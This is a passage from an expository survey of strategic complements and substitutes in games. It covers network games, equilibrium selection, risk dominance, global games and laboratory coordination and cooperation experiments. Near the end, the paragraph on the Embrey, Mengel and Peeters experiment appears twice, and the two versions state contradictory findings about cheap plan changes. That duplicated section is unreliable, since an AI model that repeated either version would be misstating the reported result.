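Monaco and Sabarwal also show that, as in games with substitutes, a change that raises the return to higher actions never leads to an equilibrium below an old one, but some players may choose lower actions. When demand in the example grows enough to raise the constants in the two best responses from 4 to 6 and from 6 to 8, the middle equilibrium moves from (2, 4) to about (1.69, 8.63). The established firm produces less in the larger market because the new firm expands so much.

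Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026), in *Network games with heterogeneous players*, study networks in which each player has two actions and their own payoffs. Some players want to do what enough of their neighbours do, others want to do the opposite, and the rest always choose the same action. They show that any such game is equivalent to one with only three types of player:

- conformists, who follow the majority of their neighbours
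- rebels, who go against the majority
- stubborn players, who never change their action

For example, a player with ten neighbours who joins a protest only if more than seven of them do acts exactly like a conformist with fourteen neighbours, four of whom never join.

A single conformist linked to a single rebel is matching pennies, so a pure equilibrium may not exist. Cao and colleagues prove that one does exist if any of these conditions holds:

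- no conformist is linked to a rebel
- there is an action such that at least half of each conformist's neighbours are either conformists or stubborn players who choose that action
- the rebels can be assigned actions so that at least half of each rebel's neighbours are rebels or stubborn players with the opposite action

Under the second condition, if every conformist chooses the action in question, none of them will want to switch, whatever the rebels do. The conformists' actions can then be treated as fixed, which leaves a game among the rebels, and such a game always has a pure equilibrium. The argument for the third condition is the same, except that the rebels' actions are fixed first. In large, sparse random networks, by contrast, there is almost surely no pure equilibrium, and if many conformists are linked to rebels, behaviour can keep oscillating.

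### Choosing the order afterwards

Relabelling can turn some games with substitutes into games with complements. In *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities* (2001 working paper, published 2004), Echenique asks how far this can go if we may order the combinations of actions in any way, even one that doesn't come from an order on each player's own actions. Echenique counts a game as having complements if some order makes the combinations a lattice and the joint best-response function increasing.

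With this definition, every game with at least two pure equilibria has complements. We can order the combinations of actions with one equilibrium at the bottom, another at the top and the rest in between, unordered among themselves. The best-response function is then increasing, because every pair to check includes the bottom or the top equilibrium, and each of these is its own best response.

In one version of the game between three cafés around a square, every open rival reduces a café's gain by the same amount. Reversing the order of individual cafés' actions can't turn this into a game with complements. But the game counts as having complements if we instead order whole combinations of actions, with the equilibrium where only café 1 is open at the bottom and the one where only café 2 is open at the top.

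Echenique shows that, in finite games with a unique equilibrium and unique best responses, such an order exists exactly when players who repeatedly best-respond at the same time never cycle, except by staying at the equilibrium. Almost every two-player, two-action game therefore either has no pure equilibrium, like matching pennies, or counts as having complements. Some zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, also count as having complements.

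We learn very little about the game from this order, however. Rationalizable strategies still lie between the smallest and the largest equilibrium, but now so does every other combination of actions. The largest equilibrium also isn't necessarily better for anyone, since we chose which one to put at the top. In the stag hunt, no other order is more informative. When one hunter hunts stag and the other hare, they swap actions if both best-respond at the same time. If the best-response function is increasing, neither of these two combinations can therefore rank above the other, so both must lie between the two equilibria.

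Echenique still considers complements useful. He compares them to compactness, a mathematical property that most spaces economists use can be given but that is still valuable in proofs. Complements are informative when combined with a game's other features. Comparative statics also limit the choice of order. Suppose a change in payoffs moves the equilibrium from e to e′, and we want to explain this as a rise caused by higher best responses. Then e′ must be above e. But if the best response to some other combination of actions x was e′ before the change and is e afterwards, e must also be above e′, so no order works.

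Monaco and Sabarwal reply that the order is often part of the problem. An order in which 5 units aren't more than 4 doesn't help if we want to know whether a tax reduces output, so they treat each player's order as a fixed part of the game. Vives and Vravosinos note that, on this view, many games don't have complements, and that in many games best responses aren't even monotone. They think choosing the order after finding the equilibria isn't very useful in practice. Ranking equilibria by spillovers also requires a meaningful order, since we have to know what it means for another player to take a higher action.

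*Characterizing Monotone Games* studies games in which a player's response may rise with one rival's action and fall with another's. It gives conditions under which such a game can be transformed so that each player's response only rises or only falls with rivals' actions. The transformation preserves useful properties, such as the equivalence between an equilibrium's stability and dominance solvability.

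### Finding the sign in data

Firms may raise their prices together because the price of steel has gone up for all of them, rather than because they are responding to each other. To find the sign of the strategic interaction, researchers need to separate a player's response to others from its response to changes that affect everyone.

Lazzati, Quah and Shirai (2023), in *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games*, test whether entry decisions across many markets are consistent with strategic substitutes. They assume that two firms in each market play a pure equilibrium, without assuming a formula for profits or a rule for choosing between equilibria. A firm must be more willing to enter when conditions favour it and less willing when its rival enters.

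This has a testable consequence. Suppose both firms enter a market and conditions then improve for firm 2. Firm 2 was willing to enter despite firm 1, so it still is, and firm 1 is still willing to enter despite firm 2. Both entering is therefore the only equilibrium. So if the mix of profit functions is the same across markets, joint entry must be at least as common in markets where conditions are better. The full test is to list every pattern of behaviour the assumptions allow and check whether some mixture of these patterns reproduces the data.

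They illustrate this with made-up data in which firm 2 has either no advantage, advantage A or advantage B:

| Firm 2's advantage | Neither enters | Only firm 2 enters | Only firm 1 enters | Both enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/12 | 3/12 | 4/12 | 2/12 |
| A | 2/12 | 4/12 | 2/12 | 4/12 |
| B | 1/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 | 3/12 |

These data pass the test, but a common model in which each advantage adds a fixed amount to firm 2's profit can't explain them. Advantage A raises the share of markets that both firms enter by more than B does, so A would have to be worth more. But B reduces the share that neither firm enters by more than A does, so B would have to be worth more. Passing the test shows only that the data are consistent with actions being substitutes. Lazzati and colleagues also apply their method to airlines' decisions about which routes to enter.

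Amiti, Itskhoki and Konings (2019), in *International Shocks, Variable Markups, and Domestic Prices*, estimate how strongly Belgian manufacturers respond to competitors' prices. Because firms in the same industry buy materials from different countries, a change in import prices affects some firms' costs more than others'. They use these differences to find out how a firm changes its price when its competitors' prices change but its own costs don't.

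On average, a firm raises its price by 4% when its competitors raise theirs by 10%, and by 6% when its own marginal cost rises by 10%. The complementarity comes from large firms, which raise their prices by around 5% when either competitors' prices or their own costs rise by 10%. Small firms just pass on their own cost increases in full. Amiti and colleagues define large firms as those with at least 100 workers, which account for over 60% of manufacturing sales.

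With the average figures, if every firm's costs rose by 10%, each would first raise its price by 6%. As firms responded to each other's increases, the total increase would grow to 8.4%, then 9.4%, and so on up to 10%. This is the multiplier from the section on complements, since 6% times 1/(1 − 0.4) is 10%. But when the currency loses value, costs rise most for large firms, which import more of their materials. Small firms' costs rise less, and they don't raise their prices in response to large firms' increases. Large firms therefore absorb some of the cost, and prices in Belgium rise by less than costs.

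## Do people reach the equilibrium that is best for all of them?

A Pareto ranking shows which equilibrium everyone would prefer, but each player must act without knowing what the others will do. In the stag hunt, a hunter who expects the other to hunt hare does best to hunt hare too, even if both know they would be better off hunting stag. If they could talk, they might agree on the stag equilibrium, which is coalition-proof, but in most of the experiments in this section the players couldn't talk. Pairs who stayed together often reached the best equilibrium, while groups of about 15 usually ended up near the worst one.

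### Risk dominance

In the stag hunt, a stag hunter gets 4 if the other also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, and a hare hunter always gets 3. Hunting stag is therefore better only if the other does so with a probability above 3/4. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and treats the two actions as equally likely, expects 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare.

This hunter chooses the action played in the risk-dominant equilibrium. Suppose a game treats two players alike and has two equilibria, one where both choose the lower action and one where both choose the higher. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either. We can also find it by multiplying, for each equilibrium, the amounts the two players would each lose by being the only one to deviate. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant,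 and this test also works when the players' payoffs differ.

A hunter who deviates alone loses 3 from the hare equilibrium and 1 from the stag equilibrium, so the products of the two hunters' losses are 9 and 1. The hare equilibrium is therefore risk-dominant, although the stag equilibrium Pareto-dominates it. If a hare were worth only 1, the products would be 1 and 9, and the stag equilibrium would be both risk-dominant and Pareto-dominant.

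Risk dominance depends only on what players lose by switching alone, so adding a term to a player's payoff that depends only on the others' actions doesn't change it. Such a term can reverse a Pareto ranking, as it did in the version of the game where stag hunters trampled their neighbour's vegetables. A hunter who switches alone there still loses 3 at the hare equilibrium and 1 at the stag equilibrium, so the hare equilibrium is both risk-dominant and better for both hunters.

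Risk dominance is part of a theory of how players choose between equilibria that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published in 1988. They gave priority to the Pareto-dominant equilibrium and used risk dominance only when that didn't settle the choice (Crawford 1991, *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*). Economists also often check whether an equilibrium survives if players make occasional small mistakes. Both equilibria of the stag hunt pass this test, as does any equilibrium in which each player's action is their only best response, so it can't be used to choose between them.

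### Global games

In 1993, Carlsson and van Damme used a model called a global game to give a reason for expecting the risk-dominant equilibrium. Suppose a hare is worth θ instead of 3, and each hunter observes θ with a small private error. A hunter who sees a value above 4 hunts hare whatever the other does. A hunter who sees a value just below 4 knows that the other is about equally likely to have seen a higher or a lower value, so there is at least about an even chance that the other will hunt hare. Hunting stag is then worth at most about 2 on average, so this hunter also hunts hare. The same reasoning applies to someone who sees a slightly lower value, and so on down to about 2. Hunting stag is always best at negative values, and the same argument working upwards from there shows that everyone who sees less than about 2 hunts stag.

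So if a hare is worth 3, both hunt hare, even though both are almost certain that it is worth 3 and that hunting stag together would give them 4. This holds however small the errors are, as long as they aren't zero. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (Golden, 2026) describes the process as contagion because it spreads from players for whom one action is always best to those who see similar values. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003) extended the method to games with complements and many actions.

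The errors can also concern many payoffs at once. For two-player games with complements in which each player's payoff has a single peak, Golden cites a 2025 working paper by Veiel showing that a single equilibrium remains as such errors shrink to zero, unless the game contains a particular kind of cycle. In such a cycle, the players take turns making switches that benefit them and end up back where they started. Golden proves that a two-player game with complements can have a cycle only if each player has at least three actions, and that every cycle has at least six steps. There are no cycles if each player's payoff is the product of a term that depends only on their own action and a term that depends only on the other's. By Veiel's theorem, such games have a unique prediction however many actions there are.

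### The lowest effort in the group

The best-known experiments on Pareto-ranked equilibria are by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty*. Their game uses Bryant's technology from 1983, in which output depends on the lowest effort in the group. Each person chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and gets, in dollars:

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

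As in Bryant's model, every common level of effort is an equilibrium, and the highest is best for everyone. If everyone chooses 7, each person gets $1.30, while someone who chooses 1 gets $0.70 whatever the others do. But someone who chooses 7 gets only $0.10 if anyone else chooses 1.

An extra unit of effort costs $0.10, and it brings in $0.20 if everyone else is already working harder than you. It is worthwhile only if the chance of that is at least 1/2, and this chance depends heavily on group size. Suppose each of the others independently chooses an effort of 7 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Choosing 7 is then worthwhile if p is at least 50% with one partner, or at least 95% with 14 others.

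Crawford summarises what happened when undergraduates at Texas A&M University played the game. After each round, the experimenters announced the lowest effort. Participants could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session. The same people often played several versions in a row:

| Version | Cost per unit of effort | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 people, 10 rounds | $0.10 | widely spread at first; 72% reached effort 1 by the last round |
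| Same groups, 5 rounds | none | 84% chose effort 7 at first; 96% reached it by the last round |
| Same groups, 5 rounds | $0.10 | 84% reached effort 1 by the last round |
| Pairs who stayed together | $0.10 | 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds |
| Pairs who changed every round | $0.10 | no clear trend |

In every large-group session where effort had a cost, the most common choice in the last round was effort 1. Telling people everyone's effort, instead of only the lowest, seems to have made little difference. Crawford reports that Isaac and colleagues found similar results in 1989 in games like the large-group one.

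To explain the effect of group size, Crawford simplifies the game so that people choose an effort of 1 or 2 and get twice the lowest effort minus their own effort. Effort 1 always gives a payoff of 1, while effort 2 gives 2 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise. Suppose people gradually move towards whichever effort has been giving the higher payoff. If they meet in random pairs and a share f choose effort 1, effort 2 gives 2(1 − f) on average, so people move towards effort 2 as long as f is below 1/2. If they all play in one large group, a single person who chooses 1 reduces the payoff from effort 2 to 0, and the others then move to 1 as well. Both equilibria are therefore stable in random pairs, but only the worse one is stable in a large group.

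Pairs who stay together have another advantage. A person who chooses 7 can hope that their partner will see the result and follow, but one person in a group of 15 has little influence on what the others do next. Crawford thinks that people in the other versions used past rounds mainly to predict what others would do, and that only people in lasting pairs also tried to influence each other.

### Changing the rule, the cost or the information

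Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil ran another experiment in which payoffs depended on the median effort in a group of nine people. Each person's payoff in dollars was 0.60 + 0.10·M − 0.05·(M − x)², where M is the median and x is that person's effort. The equilibria in which everyone chooses the same effort pay the same as in the lowest-effort game, from $0.70 at effort 1 to $1.30 at effort 7. But these groups didn't fall to the lowest effort. With three minor exceptions, they converged completely within 5 or 10 rounds to the equilibrium at their first-round median. One person's low effort can determine the lowest effort in a group, but it usually changes the median very little.

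People played the two games very differently, even though the games have the same equilibria with the same Pareto ranking. The ranking depends only on what happens when everyone chooses the same effort, while the experimental results depended on what happens when people choose different efforts.

The large groups chose effort 7 when effort was free, but most people dropped to 1 within five rounds after the cost returned. In the game with g from an earlier section, a temporary change in payoffs moved players permanently from the smallest equilibrium to the largest. The change lasted there because the largest equilibrium is stable, as a player's best response hardly changes when the other chooses slightly less. In the lowest-effort game, the best response falls by one unit for each unit that the others' lowest effort falls.

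This experiment doesn't show what a small cost would do, because with no cost nobody can lose by choosing 7. In theory, any cost between 0 and $0.20 per unit leaves the same seven equilibria with common effort. But at a cost of $0.02, extra effort would be worthwhile once the chance that everyone else was working harder passed 10%, compared with 50% at a cost of $0.10. Some of the theories that Goeree and Holt list as explanations of behaviour in coordination games allow for noise in people's choices. If people make mistakes less often when the mistakes lose them more money, a lower cost of effort would raise effort even though the equilibria stay the same.

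Communication can also help. In two-player games similar to the stag hunt, most players chose the safe action when they couldn't communicate. When one player could first send a written message saying what they intended to do, pairs usually reached the better equilibrium, even when it was risky. Competition between groups helps too. When two groups played the lowest-effort game and only the group with the higher minimum got paid, both tended to do better than groups playing alone. Effort also rose when the winning group got a bonus and the losers kept their normal payoffs.

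### Do complements help people find an equilibrium?

Even if a game has only one equilibrium, people still have to find it. When actions are strategic complements and the equilibrium is unique, players who adapt sensibly to recent play converge to it, but the theory doesn't predict how quickly, or what happens when actions are not quite complements. Chen and Gazzale (2004) tested this in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?* by changing the strength of the strategic interaction without changing the equilibrium.

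We can think of their two players as a factory and a neighbour whom its production harms. Each announces a price between 0 and 40, and the factory then decides how much to produce. For each unit, the factory pays the neighbour's price, p_2, and the neighbour receives the factory's price, p_1. If the prices differ, the factory also loses α·(p_1 − p_2)² and the neighbour loses β·(p_1 − p_2)². In equilibrium both announce 16, and the factory produces the efficient amount, whatever α and β are.

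The factory's announced price affects its own payoff only through the penalty, so its best response is to match the neighbour's price. When the factory announces a higher price, the neighbour wants more production, which it can get by lowering its own price, but the penalty gives it a reason to raise its price to match. With the numbers Chen and Gazzale chose, the neighbour's best response has a slope of (β − 20)/(β + 40), so prices are complements for both players if β is above 20. If β is below 20, they are complements for the factory and substitutes for the neighbour.

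The experiment had 324 students in 27 sessions. Each session lasted 60 rounds, and the players met a randomly chosen opponent in each round. The table shows how often their prices were within 1 of the equilibrium during the last 20 rounds when α was 20:

| β | Slope of neighbour's best response | Factory | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 30% | 30% |
| 18 | −0.03 | 46% | 61% |
| 20 | 0 | 48% | 58% |
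| 40 | 0.25 | 44% | 65% |

Raising β from 0 to 18 or 20 brought play closer to equilibrium and made it converge faster. Total surplus rose from 83% of the maximum to 94% with β = 18 and 90% with β = 20. Raising β from 18 to 20, or from 20 to 40, did not significantly change how often people played the equilibrium. Neighbours did somewhat better in early rounds with β = 20 or 40 than with β = 18, but the β = 18 group later caught up.

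People converged about as well in the game with β = 18, so they didn't need complements to converge. In that game, the neighbour's best response is almost flat, so a wrong guess about the factory's price hardly matters. If two players best-responded to each other's last price, their prices would get closer to the equilibrium in every version of the game, but with β = 0 they would do so more slowly and would swing from one side of it to the other.

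Raising β also makes players lose more from mistakes. A neighbour who is one unit away from the equilibrium price loses 40 points when β = 0 and 60 when β = 20, so the improvement may not come entirely from the slope. Chen and Gazzale separately varied how much the factory loses from mistakes by comparing α = 10 with α = 20. This had smaller effects, most of which weren't significant.

When a game has several equilibria, stability also seems to matter. Chen and Gazzale describe a 1998 experiment by Cox and Walker on two firms that compete in output, so their actions are substitutes. Participants learned to play the equilibrium when it was stable. In a version with an unstable equilibrium in the middle and two others at the edges, they didn't settle on any of the three.

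### Changing only the sign

Potters and Suetens tested whether people do better than the equilibrium in games that have only one, where both players would gain by moving away from it together. Economists had noticed that firms in experiments tend to collude more when they set prices than when they set quantities. But the two kinds of experiment usually differ in several ways at once, including the sign of the spillover and how much the firms can gain by colluding.

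Potters and Suetens compared versions of a two-player game that differed only in whether choices were strategic complements or substitutes and whether spillovers were positive or negative. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 28. The slope of the best response is 0.3 with complements and −0.3 with substitutes. In every version, both players choose 14 in equilibrium and get 27.71 points each. Their joint payoff is highest when both choose 25.5 if spillovers are positive, or 2.5 if they are negative, and each then gets 41.94 points. A player who best-responds to a partner making that choice gets 60.14 points in every version.

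The participants were 110 students, who played 30 paid rounds with the same partner and knew when the game would end. Potters and Suetens measured cooperation on a scale on which 0 is the equilibrium and 1 is the joint optimum:

| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Cooperation in the first round | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Cooperation in the last round | −0.26 | 0.12 |
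| Pairs that reached stable full cooperation | 11 of 27 | 11 of 28 |
| Average number of rounds they took | 14 | 7 |
| Average cooperation of the other pairs | −0.08 | 0.20 |

When actions were substitutes, average cooperation was 0.17 with positive spillovers and 0.24 with negative ones. When actions were complements, it was 0.42 and 0.49. The sign of the spillover made no significant difference. The difference between complements and substitutes wasn't statistically significant in the first round, so it emerged mostly as people responded to each other.

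To see why complements might help, suppose that spillovers are positive and a cooperative player chooses 25.5, while a selfish partner best-responds. The partner chooses about 17.4 with complements, which is above the equilibrium, and about 10.6 with substitutes, which is below it. The pair's average cooperation is then 0.65 with complements and 0.35 with substitutes, although in both cases one player is fully cooperative and the other is fully selfish.

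The cooperative player also has more reason to take a small step with complements. Under the experiment's payoffs, a player who moves from 14 to 15 gains about 0.5 points if the partner best-responds, because the partner also moves up. With substitutes, the partner's best response is to move down, and the player loses about 0.8 points.

This explanation fits the pairs that never reached full cooperation, since they account for most of the difference between the two games. It also fits the gap between the two players' choices, which averaged 4.4 with substitutes and 1.6 with complements. In both games, almost all pairs that reached the joint optimum stayed there until the last few rounds.

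However, people on average responded in the same direction as their partner's last move even when actions were substitutes, though less than when they were complements, so they weren't simply best-responding. Potters and Suetens attribute this to reciprocity. If people reward cooperation and punish selfishness, a partner's higher action makes them want to act higher, even if their payoffs in the game give them the opposite incentive.

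Complements can also keep people away from an equilibrium that is good for them. Potters and Suetens cite an experiment by Fehr and Tyran (2008) in which a shock moved an efficient equilibrium to a different price. Participants took longer to reach the new equilibrium when prices were complements. Someone who expects others to change their prices slowly has a reason to stay close to the old price when prices are complements, but to move further from it when they are substitutes. In both experiments, complements made the group deviate further from the equilibrium when some of its members did. This helped when the deviation was towards the joint optimum and hurt when the equilibrium was already efficient.

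### When nobody knows which round is the last

Mermer, Müller and Suetens (2016), in *Cooperation in Indefinitely Repeated Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, used the payoffs with positive spillovers from Potters and Suetens's experiment, but their games had no fixed end. After each round, the game continued with 90% probability, so it lasted ten rounds on average. The 160 participants played at least 20 of these games, each time with a randomly chosen partner.

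This brings back the problem of choosing between equilibria. Always choosing 14 is still an equilibrium, but so is always choosing 25.5 if each player would respond to any deviation by choosing 14 from then on. A player who deviates gains 60.14 − 41.94 = 18.20 points once, then loses 41.94 − 27.71 = 14.23 points in every later round. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if the probability of another round is at least 56%, whether actions are complements or substitutes.

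The average choice was 18.70 with complements and 19.09 with substitutes, which is 0.41 and 0.44 on the scale from Potters and Suetens. The difference wasn't significant, but it hides two larger ones that point in opposite directions:

| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Fully cooperative choices, last ten games | about 40% | about 25% |
| Fully cooperative first-round choices, by the end | about 25% | about 5% |
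| Average of all other choices | 16.65 | 17.59 |
| Average response to a partner choosing one unit higher | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The last two rows exclude choices at the joint optimum. People who didn't fully cooperate chose somewhat higher numbers when actions were complements, as in the earlier experiment, but the difference wasn't significant. Significantly more people went straight to the joint optimum when actions were substitutes.

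Mermer and colleagues attribute this to cooperation being riskier with complements. If one player cooperates by choosing 25.5 and the other best-responds, the cooperator gets 5.89 points with complements and 10.71 with substitutes. If both defect by choosing the best response to 25.5, each gets 34.90 with complements and 18.17 with substitutes.

As in the stag hunt, we can measure this risk by how confident a player has to be in the other. Suppose each player either always chooses the best response to 25.5, or starts at 25.5 and then copies the other's previous choice. Copying is the better choice if the chance that the other player also copies is above 39% with complements, but only above about 4% with substitutes. Mermer and colleagues connect this to earlier experiments on coordination games, including the one by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, in which people chose the Pareto-dominant action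 less often when it was riskier.

*Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes* (2021) reports that first-round choices were significantly more cooperative with substitutes than with complements. This advantage disappeared during each game because people were more inclined to follow a partner's cooperative moves when actions were complements.

Mermer and colleagues think the length of the game explains why their results differ from those of Potters and Suetens. Players who know they have 30 rounds together can raise their choices gradually, and they often took around ten rounds to reach the joint optimum. In a game that might end at any time, cooperation depends more on whether somebody risks cooperating in the first round.

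An experiment by Embrey, Mengel and Peeters supports this view. Participants chose a first action and a plan for responding to their partner, and the experimenters varied how costly it was to change the plan later. Mermer and colleagues report that people chose the joint optimum more often with substitutes than with complements when changing the plan was costly, and less often when it cost little. Someone who can't easily react to a selfish partner risks more by cooperating, and the loss is larger when actions are complements.

 

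Mermer and colleagues report that people chose the joint optimum more often with substitutes than with complements when changing the plan was costly, and more often with complements when it was cheap. Someone who can't easily react to a selfish partner risks more by cooperating, and the loss is larger when actions are complements.

A preliminary meta-analysis of price-setting, quantity-setting and similar experiments, by a member of Mermer's team, is consistent with this. It finds that complements favour cooperation more when the game has a known end.

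The experiments therefore lead to different conclusions about which markets are most prone to collusion. Potters and Suetens's results suggest markets where actions are complements, as they often are when firms set prices. Mermer and colleagues instead suggest that competition authorities should pay particular attention to markets with substitutes, because firms there may be more likely to reach the joint optimum. Like participants in the later experiment, real firms rarely know when their competition will end, but they often face the same rivals for years, which gives them time to build cooperation gradually.
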